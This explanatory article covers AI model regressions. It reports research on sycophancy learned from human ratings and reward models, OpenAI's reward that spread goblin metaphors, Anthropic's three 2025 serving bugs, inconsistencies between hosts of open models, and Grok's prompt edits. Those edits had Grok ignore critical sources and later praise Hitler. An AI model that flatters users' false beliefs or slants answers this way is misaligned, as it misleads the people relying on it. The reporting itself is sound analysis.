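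The exception was when users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters. The gap there was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, while people in Community Alignment slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. ChatGPT's thumbs buttons are more like Chatbot Arena, because in both, real users rate replies to their own messages. OpenAI also admitted that it had underestimated how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, where such claims are likely to come up.

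Shapira and colleagues suggest that the source of the ratings may matter so much because someone who holds a false belief will tend to prefer an answer that matches it. They therefore expect the bias to be strongest when the person who wrote the question also rates the answer. They did not test this conjecture, but it applies to the thumbs buttons, which users press to rate answers to their own questions. They also cite a 2024 study led by Mrinank Sharma, which found that people were more likely to prefer answers matching the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness.

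To test how reward models behave, the researchers took factual questions, added a hint that the user believed a wrong answer, and generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made agreement more common on the questions where agreeing replies had scored higher on average, as the theory predicts, and less common on the rest.

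Bhattacharjee and colleagues found modest gaps, which weaken the claim that people generally prefer flattery. They argue that the gaps also weaken the simple account in which human feedback teaches models to flatter. But they did not train any models on the preference data, and the work by Shapira and colleagues shows how training can turn a slight bias in the reward into a larger change in behavior. OpenAI's explanation requires only that the ratings favored agreement in some kinds of conversation, and the Chatbot Arena figures support that.

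Bhattacharjee and colleagues did train models in a separate experiment, this time with a language model as the judge. They chose 20 values likely to encourage agreement, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had another model write grading instructions for each. The instructions for supportiveness penalized answers that challenged the user's position, although nobody had asked for this penalty. They then trained copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, using grading instructions that emphasized each value or its opposite.

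After 1,000 training steps, the models trained to emphasize the values agreed inappropriately in 39.88% of tests, compared with 36.93% for the models trained on the opposites. The gap was 0.34 points after ten steps, and by the end it was in the same direction for all 20 values. This is direct evidence that a well-meant reward can produce sycophancy and that further training increases it. But the effect was small, and the researchers had deliberately picked values likely to produce it. With 20 values chosen at random, emphasizing some led to more inappropriate agreement than training on their opposites, while emphasizing others led to less.

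OpenAI also observed that memory sometimes made the flattery worse. In tests of 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph description of the user just before the question. This raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini, a smaller model related to the one updated in April. The profiles were synthetic, and the researchers had designed each question to draw agreement from the person described, so real memories would probably have less effect. Still, the result is consistent with OpenAI's observation.

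### How a playful reward spread goblins

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to let users choose among several default personalities. One that it later offered, Nerdy, led to another reward failure, which was harmless and easier to trace. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models had started mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors.

OpenAI first noticed ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include the word in their investigation. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" had risen by 52%. The increases didn't seem alarming, and OpenAI looked for a cause only after GPT-5.4, when the mentions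 became much more common.

The system prompt for ChatGPT's Nerdy personality asked for playful language. Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI then compared answers to the same training tasks with and without creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, the reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the answers with creature words higher.

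That explains the goblins in Nerdy but not those elsewhere, since OpenAI applied the reward only to training examples with the Nerdy prompt. As mentions of goblins rose in those examples, they rose by nearly the same proportion in examples without the prompt. The same weights produce both kinds of answer, so a habit learned in one setting can carry over to another. OpenAI also reused some of the model's answers for supervised fine-tuning, which could pass the habit from one generation to the next. The training data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins.

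OpenAI inferred this from trends during training and doesn't report retraining a model without the Nerdy reward, so the explanation is likely but not proven. An experiment at Meta supports the idea that a habit can spread without a direct reward. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text that their reward model scored, so emojis could not affect the score. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, which the researchers attribute to the model copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation.

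OpenAI took about four months from first measuring the rise in goblin mentions to tracing it to Nerdy, even though "goblin", unlike flattery, is easy to count. OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026. It also removed the faulty reward from training and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had, even though OpenAI never offered Nerdy with it. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt of Codex, its coding tool, telling GPT-5.5 not to mention goblins, raccoons, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us* reports that OpenAI published this prompt on GitHub, with the instruction in it twice, and explained the goblins later the same week.

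## The three serving bugs that degraded Claude in August and September 2025

Claude got worse in August and September 2025 because of three bugs in its serving stack, the hardware and software that run a trained model. GPT-4o's flattery and the goblins, by contrast, came from training. The bugs overlapped in time but affected different models and produced different symptoms, so some users complained while others saw nothing wrong. Most of the figures and dates here come from Anthropic's 17 September postmortem, the only detailed account by anyone who could see inside the system.

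| | Misrouting | Output corruption | Compiler fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 August | 25 August | 25 or 26 August |
| Models | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Haiku 3.5; probably Opus 3 and possibly Sonnet 4 |
| Platforms | Anthropic's own, Amazon Bedrock and Google Vertex AI | Anthropic's own API, on Google's chips only | Anthropic's own API, on Google's chips only |
| Published scale | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | None | None |
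| End | Fix deployed on 4 September; rollout complete by 16 September (18 September on Bedrock) | 28 August for the Opus models, 2 September for Sonnet 4 | Rollback on 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3; no date for Sonnet 4 |

### One model on three kinds of chip

Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and NVIDIA's GPUs, which gives it more capacity in more parts of the world. In a 2026 announcement, Anthropic said that using different chips also lets it match each workload to the chip that suits it best and makes its service more resilient. At the time of the bugs, it sold access to Claude through its own API and two cloud services, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI.

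The weights are meant to behave the same on every chip, but each kind of chip needs its own optimized code to run them. Claude is also too large for a single chip, so engineers split each copy across tens of chips or more, and those chips have to combine their results for every token.

Rounding adds another difficulty because the order in which numbers are added can change the result. Claude computes its next-token probabilities in bf16, a 16-bit number format with eight binary digits of precision. Between 256 and 512, bf16 can hold only even numbers. Adding 1 to 256 therefore rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again, but adding the two 1s together first and then adding 256 gives 258. Chips usually keep running totals in a more precise format, so real discrepancies are much smaller. Even a tiny one can still change which of two almost equally likely tokens is chosen, which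 can change the rest of the reply.

Engineers therefore can't test two chips just by checking that they produce identical text. Anthropic says it aims to give users the same quality on every platform. It has to measure quality over many answers, and normal variation can hide a modest drop on one platform.

Anthropic kept serving Claude on three kinds of chip after the bugs, but some engineers doubt that the arrangement is worth the trouble. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Philipp Schmid of Google DeepMind, who wondered whether the flexibility justified slower development and a worse experience for customers. Schmid works for a competitor whose parent company makes one of the three chips, and the bugs only partly support him. Misrouting occurred on Anthropic's own platform, Bedrock and Vertex AI, and had no obvious connection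 with the variety of chips. The other two bugs were specific to TPUs, so they did not affect requests that ran on Trainium or NVIDIA chips, but they could have affected every request at a company that used only TPUs.

### Short requests on long-context servers

In August 2025, Anthropic was preparing to offer Sonnet 4 with a one-million-token context window and had configured a separate group of servers for this. On 5 August, a routing error began sending some ordinary short requests to those servers.

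Anthropic doesn't explain why short requests got worse answers on the long-context servers. Some methods of extending a context window can make a model slightly worse on short texts because they rescale the numbers that encode each token's position. In *Anthropic full postmortem*, a thread of critical notes on the disclosure, Kellogg (2025) guesses that these servers ran a version of the model with different training. If he's right, misrouted users were getting different weights under the same name. Anthropic says only that the servers were "configured for" the longer window, which fits either explanation.

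The error stayed small for more than three weeks. Then on 29 August, engineers made a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, and unintentionally sent many more short requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the share of misrouted Sonnet 4 requests was 20 times its initial level.

Anthropic's routing is also "sticky", meaning that follow-ups tend to go to the server that answered the first request. Companies commonly route this way because that server may have saved its calculations for the earlier part of the conversation. Sticky routing doesn't change the number of bad replies much, but it concentrates them among users whose first request went to a faulty server.

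If 1,000 people each send 50 messages and 0.8% of the 50,000 messages go to the wrong servers, 400 replies are bad. If the router chooses a server afresh for every message, about 330 people get a bad reply, and most of them get just one. If each person's first message fixes the server for all 50, only eight people are affected, but all 50 of their replies are bad. Real routing was somewhere in between, since a follow-up was likely, but not certain, to reach the same server.

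About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during the period had at least one message misrouted. Anthropic first described this as 30% of Claude Code users, then changed the wording to count only those who had made requests. The figure is hard to interpret because Anthropic has not published how many bad replies each person received, and some developers might have had only one while others had many.

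Misrouting was much rarer on the cloud services. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock and affected less than 0.0004% of requests on Google's Vertex AI, or fewer than one in 250,000. A company that bought Claude through Google would almost certainly not have noticed the problem, and could reasonably have dismissed the complaints online.

In the status notices in *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic listed the bug as resolved on 9 September and gave its last day as 4 September, when the corrected routing logic began to roll out. But the rollout was still unfinished, and the postmortem's figures for Vertex AI include misrouted requests up to 16 September. Anthropic therefore seems to have declared the problem over about a week too early, though the remaining misrouting may have been slight.

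### Stray characters and broken code

On 25 August Anthropic deployed a misconfiguration to the TPU servers behind its API. As a result, a performance optimization occasionally gave a high probability to a token that should rarely appear. An answer to a question in English might have Chinese characters or the Thai greeting "สวัสดี" in the middle of it. The bug also produced obvious syntax errors in code.

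Top-p sampling, which discards the least likely tokens, offers little protection against this. Suppose a Thai token should have a probability of one in a billion, but the fault raises it to 5%. With the threshold at 0.99, top-p sampling keeps the token, and the software picks it about one time in 20. Such errors do more harm in code than in an essay, because a stray character will often stop a program from running, while a reader can skip a stray word.

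Anthropic noticed part of the problem quickly. In its first public notice, quoted in Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, it said Opus 4.1 had problems from 17:30 UTC on 25 August to 02:00 on 28 August (56.5 hours). It blamed a rollout of its inference (serving) stack, which it had reversed for Opus 4.1 and was reversing for Opus 4.

Those dates match the postmortem's dates for output corruption in the Opus models, so this was presumably the same bug. But Sonnet 4 kept producing corrupted text for another five days, until Anthropic rolled back the change on 2 September. The postmortem doesn't explain the gap. Perhaps nobody had yet realized that Sonnet 4 had the same bug, which would have been easy to miss while misrouting was also making Sonnet 4 worse.

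### How a repair exposed a compiler fault

The third bug involved two faults, and Anthropic's workaround for the first had been hiding the second. Both affected the step in which a TPU picks the next token. A compiler called XLA turns Anthropic's code for that step into instructions for the chip and rearranges the calculations to make them faster.

The first fault was a precision mismatch. Near 10, bf16 can represent only multiples of 0.0625, so scores of 10.01 and 10.03 both become 10.0. The TPU's vector processor works natively in fp32, a 32-bit format that keeps about seven significant digits, enough to distinguish the two scores. By default, XLA may convert some bf16 operations to fp32 to save time. The extra precision causes problems when two steps that need to agree use different formats.

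In a simplified case, one step computes the highest score in fp32 as 10.03. The next step should keep every token that scores at least that much. But it uses bf16 scores, in which the top token has only 10.0, so it discards that token.

Anthropic encountered this fault in December 2024, when its TPU code sometimes dropped the most probable token at a temperature of zero, the setting at which that token should always be chosen. Engineers added a workaround for that case. By August 2025 they had traced the problem to the precision mismatch, which was the expected behavior of an XLA setting. They rewrote the sampling code to remove the mismatch and took out the workaround because they believed they had fixed the root cause.

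Anthropic gives two dates for deploying the rewrite, 25 August in its summary of the bug and 26 August in its longer explanation. The later date is more likely, because Anthropic's timeline mentions deployments on both days and the one on 25 August caused the output corruption. Its status notice of 9 September also lists 26 August as the start of the problem.

Removing the workaround exposed a second bug, in an operation called approximate top-k, which finds the k highest-scoring tokens quickly by allowing a few mistakes. *TPU-KNN* (Chern, Hechtman and colleagues, 2022), the Google paper that introduced the method, explains that AI chips multiply matrices extremely fast but have much less capacity for comparing numbers. In one of the paper's examples, a TPU V4 can run only about four instructions besides matrix multiplication for each score it computes before they slow it down, and an NVIDIA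 A100 can run about 16. An exact search for the top scores would need more instructions than that.

*Faster Approx. Top-K* (Samaga, Yerram and colleagues, 2025) timed exact and approximate selection in a different task, picking out the largest 2% of the values inside one part of Gemma 2 9B, a Google model. Compared with the matrix multiplication that produced the values, exact selection took 27 times as long on a newer TPU, and approximate selection took nine times as long. The figures for choosing tokens will differ, but these give an idea of why Anthropic wanted the faster operation.

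The method divides the scores into buckets, keeps the highest score in each bucket and sorts only those. Suppose three buckets contain 9 and 2, 8 and 7, and 3 and 1, and the software needs the top three scores. The method returns 9, 8 and 3 instead of 9, 8 and 7, because 7 is in the same bucket as 8. But it always keeps the highest score overall, because that score is also the highest in its bucket.

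With L buckets, Chern and colleagues estimate the share of the true top k that the method finds as

expected recall = ((L − 1) / L)^(k − 1)

The version in JAX, the programming library that Anthropic uses with XLA, has a default target of 95%. The formula gives about 960 buckets for finding the top 50 tokens at that rate. This is somewhat more than necessary, because the formula counts both scores in a shared bucket as lost when the method keeps one. Samaga and colleagues show that about half as many buckets are enough.

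The mistakes also mostly affect lower-ranked tokens, where they matter least. With 960 buckets, the second-best token is lost only if it shares a bucket with the best one, which happens about once in 1,000 times. The 50th-best is lost if it shares a bucket with any of the 49 tokens ranked above it, which happens about 5% of the time. Anthropic had accepted the approximation on the understanding that it would affect only the least likely tokens, which was nearly true of a working version.

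However, the compiled operation sometimes returned completely wrong results on TPUs and could drop the most probable token. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04. If the first is missing, the software rescales the other two to 0.60 and 0.40. The second token then appears 60% of the time instead of 6%, or every time at a temperature of zero.

The second-best token is usually a sensible word, so the resulting text would often look normal, and the error would be harder to notice than a Thai greeting. In the earlier example about the capital of France, losing "Paris" would leave "The" with a 73% probability and "Lyon" with 27%. A reply that starts with "The" can still reach the right answer, but one that starts with "Lyon" probably won't.

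Engineers also had trouble reproducing the fault. It appeared only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a chip processes together). It changed depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. The code also gave correct results on ordinary processors.

Roune, who led the software work on an earlier Google TPU, calls intermittent errors like this the worst kind of bug, because testing can miss them and they can then go unnoticed for a long time. He considers XLA the best-tested compiler of its type and suspects that approximate top-k was tested too little because it was new. That is doubtful, since Google had published the method three years earlier.

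Others thought Anthropic should have tested more itself. InfoQ quotes Hacker News commenter Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests, which check small pieces of software separately. He pointed out that Anthropic's published test for the compiler bug only printed its results. His criticism seems fair, because a correct top-k operation always returns the highest score, which is easy to check automatically. But a test would have caught this bug only if it had used an affected configuration and batch size, and it might also have needed the same surrounding operations.

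Anthropic first saw the fault in Haiku 3.5 and rolled back the change. It later noticed complaints about Opus 3 that fit the same pattern and rolled back the change there too. It never reproduced the fault in Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change as a precaution. Anthropic worked with Google's XLA team on the compiler, and meanwhile switched to exact top-k and moved some further calculations to fp32.

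Exact selection had once been too slow, but during the investigation the engineers found that it no longer was. Anthropic accepted what it called a minor loss of efficiency, without giving a figure. The fix also slightly changed which tokens are kept near the top-p threshold, and Anthropic warned that in rare cases customers might benefit from adjusting their settings.

### Accusations of throttling

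By late August, developers were posting examples of poor answers from Claude on Reddit, X and YouTube. Some suspected that Anthropic was throttling Claude or had quietly changed the model, as The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports. According to InfoQ, Anthropic's head of reliability, Todd Underwood, later acknowledged that the company had struggled with capacity and reliability through much of July and August, so the suspicion was understandable.

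On 9 September Anthropic wrote on its status page that it never intentionally lowers quality "as a result of demand or other factors". *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025), an unhappy user's post on the blog I Like Kill Nerds, linked the decline to Claude Code usage limits that Anthropic had introduced on 28 August. The blogger suspected that Anthropic had either damaged quality by rushing out the limits, or deliberately weakened Claude to manage load and then lied about it. He demanded change logs, routing percentages and exact rollout times.

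Eight days later, Anthropic's postmortem gave many of the dates and some of the percentages, and repeated the denial. The details fit bugs better than a secret policy. Misrouting began more than three weeks before the new limits, and sending short requests to servers set up for million-token ones would be an odd way to save money. The timing would also have been terrible for such a policy. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic status*, noted that the problems coincided with the launch of GPT-5, which he saw as the first rival in over a year to feel truly competitive with Claude for writing code.

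Anthropic's denial is about intent, but a company under pressure to serve more people with the same chips can also make its model worse by accident. Trying to run Claude efficiently did contribute to the damage. A load-balancing change made the first bug much worse, a performance optimization was involved in the second, and the third was in a shortcut that Anthropic had adopted for speed. In the first notice, copied in IsDown's *Outage in Anthropic* (2025), Anthropic acknowledged that it often makes changes meant to improve efficiency.

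The Decoder concluded that the postmortem had proved users right. Something was wrong, but the three bugs may not explain everything they reported. Until 25 August the only known fault was misrouting, which at first affected 0.8% of requests to one model. Sticky routing could have made this fault severe for a few people, but it seems too small to explain all the complaints from early August. Willison observed that complaints about declining models often turn out to be unfounded.

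Some later complaints also remain unexplained. The angry blogger described Opus 4.1 losing track of a 7,000-word document after 2,000 words, and on 9 September Anthropic was still monitoring reports of problems with the model. The only Opus 4.1 problem the postmortem identifies is the corruption that ended on 28 August. One person's bad session is weak evidence of another bug, but Anthropic never reported the outcome of its monitoring.

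Kellogg appreciated the detail but called it "the minimum level of transparency" and thought customers deserved more. Without a failure rate for the second and third bugs, a customer who got a bad answer from Haiku 3.5 in late August can't tell how likely it is that the compiler caused it.

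## Other faults in the software that runs models

Eighteen months before Claude's bugs, a serving fault made ChatGPT produce gibberish. On 20 February 2024, users began posting ChatGPT replies that mixed English with Spanish and nonsense words. Gizmodo reported that ChatGPT sometimes repeated one phrase until it filled the screen.

OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) attributes the responses to an "optimization to the user experience". Kernels, the small programs that each carry out one operation on a chip, gave incorrect results on certain GPU configurations, so ChatGPT picked the wrong tokens. Software handles each token as a number. OpenAI wrote that the numbers were only slightly wrong, but a neighboring number can stand for an unrelated word.

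OpenAI announced an investigation, said seven minutes later that it had identified the problem, and declared ChatGPT normal about seven and a half hours after the first notice. It didn't say when the faulty change went live, so how long users were exposed to it is unknown. Gibberish is easy to notice, whereas Claude's compiler bug, which often left the output plausible, lasted more than a week.

Some serving faults produce no text. OpenAI's *Elevated errors on ChatGPT* (2024) reports that on 17 June 2024 the company started a rollback because of a problem with the inference engine, the program that loads a model's weights and generates its tokens. The rollback caused failures elsewhere in the service. At one point most requests failed, and another bug gave users empty replies. The incident lasted less than two and a half hours.

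### How often engine bugs corrupt the text

Companies rarely publish lists of bugs in the software that runs their models, but bug records for open-source engines are public. In *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) classified 929 bugs from five of these engines, including vLLM, which is designed for cloud servers, and llama.cpp, which also runs on personal computers and phones. They took random samples of resolved bug reports up to 1 December 2024 and read the discussions and code changes to work out what had gone wrong.

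Crashes accounted for 65% of the symptoms and unexpected output for 13%. Unexpected output was more common among bugs that appeared while a model was serving requests, at 121 of 664 (18%). The researchers report that over 35% of all bugs had symptoms other than a crash, but that figure also includes slow responses, hangs and features that didn't work.

Of the 121 serving bugs with unexpected output, 102 affected the text itself. Garbled characters were the most common symptom, with 37 cases, followed by meaningless text with 20. In another 17, the output differed between setups even with all randomness switched off. The rest involved replies of the wrong length or endless repetition. Users would notice most of these, but a bug that made a model slightly worse at mathematics might never be reported, so the study probably undercounts subtle faults.

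Just over 60% of the causes of unexpected output were errors in the engine's own functions, such as an incorrectly implemented algorithm. One vLLM bug, for example, was in the code that encodes each token's position. Configuration problems were the next most common cause. One engine produced wrong tokens when a user converted a model to 8-bit precision but ran it with 16-bit settings. In llama.cpp, simultaneous requests shared a sampling variable that should have been separate for each, so one request could interfere with another.

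*Beyond Microservices* (2026) summarizes a second study, of vLLM and Hugging Face's Transformers library, in which about 40% of bugs came from code that called other code incorrectly. Liu and colleagues put only about 7% of causes in that category. The two teams probably defined the category differently, so neither percentage is strong evidence of how common these bugs are. More usefully, the second study found that the software's existing tests had missed most of the bugs, often because the test cases were inadequate.

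### The same model from different hosts

Serving faults are easier to see in openly released models, because anyone can download the weights and many companies sell access to the same model. If two hosts use the unaltered weights, any difference in behavior must come from how they run the model.

Meta made this argument in April 2025, when users complained about its new Llama 4 models and some accused it of training them on benchmark questions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied the accusation and attributed the uneven quality to hosts' software that still needed work, VentureBeat reported. He said Meta had released the models as soon as they were ready and that he expected the public versions to take several days to stabilize.

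A test in *Initial impressions of Llama 4* (Willison, 2025) gives him some support. Through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to various hosts, the model repeated "The reason)" until it ran out of tokens. When Willison later sent the same prompt directly to the host Groq, he got a short summary that followed his instructions. A broken host probably caused the first result, but one prompt isn't enough to establish what Meta trained on.

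Better data came four months later, after OpenAI released an open model called gpt-oss-120b. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis ran the model through different hosts on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics exam, with reasoning effort set to high. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) gives the median scores over 32 runs from both the first test and a later one, after some hosts had made fixes.

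| Host | First results | Results on 20 August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras, Nebius, Fireworks, Deepinfra, Novita, Together.ai | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Parasail | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Amazon | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| Microsoft Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Google Vertex AI | Not listed | 83.3% |
| CompactifAI | 36.7% | Not listed |

The exam has 30 questions, so Azure's first score meant four fewer correct answers than the leaders got. Lucas Pickup, a Microsoft employee, explained that Azure had been running an old version of vLLM that ignored the reasoning-effort setting and ran every request at medium effort. Azure customers would have received fluent, sensible answers from the right model, with nothing to suggest a fault.

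CompactifAI's score is not a fair comparison because the company sells heavily compressed models, so its weights were different. Amazon's shortfall is harder to dismiss because it trailed the leading host on all three tests. Durner reports in *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies* that the gap was 6.3 percentage points on a science test, 10 on the AIME and 4.9 on a test of following instructions. A different host led each test, and the best of a dozen scores usually includes some luck, so these gaps are probably a little too large. Durner adds that Amazon's later results were higher. Willison had found no explanation of what went wrong.

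In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced an index of how much of a model's accuracy each host preserves, starting with gpt-oss-120b and two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The company runs the official weights on its own servers and scores every host against that reference, with 100% meaning a match. This is a better baseline than the top-scoring host, as long as the company has set up its own copy correctly.

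### Why the copies differ

The most detailed diagnosis concerns Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi is known for tool calling, in which a model writes a structured request for another program, such as a web search, to carry out. Moonshot published a 4,000-request test of this ability. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* reports that when an engineer ran the test on vLLM, the model produced 218 valid tool calls, compared with 1,286 on Moonshot's own service.

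Most of the failures came from the chat template, which turns a list of messages into the single text that a model reads. The template inserts markers to show who is speaking, and the last one should open the assistant's turn. Kimi's template added that marker only if vLLM passed it an option that the template code didn't explicitly declare. As a security measure, vLLM passed only explicitly declared options. The prompt therefore stopped after the user's message, and Kimi continued the conversation in plain text instead of answering.

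A second fault affected conversations in which an earlier message was empty. vLLM converted the empty text into a list containing an empty text item, and the template then printed the list's programming notation into the prompt.

The third fault occurred in vLLM's parser, the code that extracts tool calls from the model's finished text. Kimi's rules require each tool call to have a name such as "functions.search:2", but the model sometimes wrote "search:2", particularly when names earlier in the conversation were in the wrong format. The parser discarded these otherwise valid calls because their names had no dot.

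vLLM's treatment of options was deliberate, and Kimi's template worked on Moonshot's servers, so separate tests of the engine and the model could both have passed. The failure appeared only when someone ran them together.

After Moonshot corrected the template, the number of valid calls rose to about 1,000 (vLLM's account gives 971 in its text and 1,007 in its table). By the table's count, 318 of 1,325 attempted calls were still invalid, partly because Kimi sometimes called tools that the current request didn't offer. Moonshot's service prevents this with a program called the Enforcer, which blocks any token that would lead to an unavailable tool. The service also renames old tool calls to follow Kimi's format. Moonshot's perfect score therefore depended on both the weights and these safeguards, and a host that downloaded only the weights could not expect to match it.

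Settings can also differ. After releasing a later model, Kimi K2 Thinking, Moonshot AI heard about strange benchmark results and traced a significant portion of them to the wrong sampling settings. Moonshot's own service now enforces a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 when the model is reasoning, according to the company's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*. Context limits vary too. Meta advertised a window of ten million tokens for one Llama 4 model, but early hosts offered between 128,000 and 328,000. If a host or an application shortens a long document to fit, the model can't use the missing part.

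Hosts may also quantize a model, which means storing its weights with fewer bits to save memory and time. In a simple version, the software picks a step size s and replaces each weight w with the nearest multiple of it:

w′ = s × round(w / s)

Four bits allow only 16 different multiples of s. If s is 0.1, a weight of 0.234 becomes 0.2 and a weight of 0.07 becomes 0.1. Each error is small, and a short test may show no effect, but reasoning models write very long answers. Suppose quantization adds a one-in-100,000 chance at each token of a mistake the model never recovers from. A 500-token reply would fail for this reason 0.5% of the time, and a 50,000-token reply 39% of the time.

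Moonshot chose its tests with this in mind. It uses the AIME, with answers of up to 98,304 tokens, to reveal damage from quantization and bugs in the KV cache, where an engine stores its calculations for earlier text. A five-minute test of reading text in images checks for basic faults in image handling. The full set takes about 15 hours on 16 GPUs, which is manageable for a new release but slow for a host that changes its software every day.

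Moonshot AI had already complained in *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) that Kimi's performance varied between hosts and that buyers had no easy way to check. Its 2026 post calls the differences "widespread". Moonshot sells access to Kimi and benefits if rival hosts look unreliable, and the 2026 post gives no scores for those hosts. But Moonshot released most of the test code, so a host that disagrees can run the tests itself.

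### Different answers at temperature zero

Even at a temperature of zero, a correct copy of a model often gives different text for the same prompt, which makes it harder to check a host. Willison points out that if the text were always the same, the model's developer could publish some prompts with the expected answers.

In September 2025, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, argued that a common explanation for why a model's outputs vary on the same prompt is mostly wrong. According to that explanation, a GPU's many cores finish in an unpredictable order, which changes the order of additions and so the rounding. The order of additions does affect rounding. When the company added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders, it got 102 different totals. But the software used to run language models generally adds in a fixed order, so when the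 company repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, every result was identical to the last bit.

The order in which the software adds numbers can change with the number of requests in a batch. Suppose one step requires a long sum for each request. In a large batch, each core can calculate one request's sum from start to finish. In a small batch, many cores would be idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and then adds their partial totals. This changes the rounding even though the numbers are the same. Batch size depends on how many people are using the service, so one user's request can slightly alter the scores used to generate another user's reply.

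Thinking Machines tested the idea on Qwen3-235B, an open model, by sending "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero. It got 80 different responses, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were the same for the first 102 tokens. They first differed on Feynman's birthplace, which was "Queens, New York" in 992 responses and "New York City" in eight.

Thinking Machines then replaced the kernels with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 texts were identical. This is strong evidence that batch size caused the differences in vLLM, the engine used in the experiment, by changing the order of addition. A commercial service may have other sources of variation, such as several kinds of chip. The company also used its method to remove the mismatch between the programs that generate and score answers in reinforcement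 learning.

This kind of variation is not a regression. Both versions of Feynman's birthplace are correct, because Queens is part of New York City. OpenAI published a compatibility test for gpt-oss that checks whether a host has implemented features such as tool calling correctly, rather than relying on identical text.

Making text repeatable slows generation. On one GPU, with a smaller Qwen model, the ordinary version of vLLM took 26 seconds to generate 1,000 short replies. The first repeatable version took 55 seconds, and a better kernel for one of the main operations cut that to 42. Thinking Machines had made little effort to optimize the code, so the remaining 62% increase is probably more than a host would have to accept. The guarantee would apply only to one combination of hardware and software, so two hosts with different GPUs could each give repeatable answers that differ from the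 other's.

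## Unapproved and mistaken changes to Grok's instructions

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had three public failures in 2025 that xAI traced to its instructions, not to its weights or servers. In February, a new line in the prompt instructed Grok to ignore sources critical of Musk and Donald Trump. In May, Grok responded to questions about baseball by discussing South Africa, and in July it praised Hitler. Many of Grok's answers are public because anyone on Musk's social network X can get a reply there by typing "@grok" in a post.

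### Why a few words change every reply

An edit to the system prompt can change every reply as soon as the servers load it, without any training, because the prompt comes before every conversation. Other methods take more work. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* gives the example of Golden Gate Claude, a 2024 demonstration for which Anthropic found and amplified the parts of the model that represent the Golden Gate Bridge. Two computer scientists told the news site 404 Media that someone who wanted to change a chatbot very quickly, and didn't care about side effects, would edit its prompt.

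The side effects arise because nothing enforces the limits of an instruction in a prompt. A programmer can write a rule that runs only when a question mentions South Africa, but putting the same condition in a prompt just makes the model more likely to behave that way. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, said in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that language models don't "precisely understand their system prompts".

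To measure the effect of prompt edits alone, The New York Times put 41 political questions to Grok through the API, using xAI's prompts from different dates, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. By 11 July, xAI's edits had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions. Answers to about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). Musk had complained that Grok was too "woke", so presumably many of the leftward shifts were unintended. A business version of Grok without the editorial instructions gave much more neutral answers.

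Companies often don't review prompts the way they review code. An edit in plain English looks harmless and won't crash the program, and staff can often make it in a settings file without releasing new software. Companies also use prompts for emergency repairs, when they are least willing to wait for a review. In February 2025, after Grok responded that Trump deserved the death penalty, xAI added a line to its prompt to stop it from commenting on such questions while engineers looked for the cause. Platformer describes similar "hotfixes" that the writer Drew Breunig found in Claude's 17,000-word system prompt.

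### February: sources about Musk and Trump

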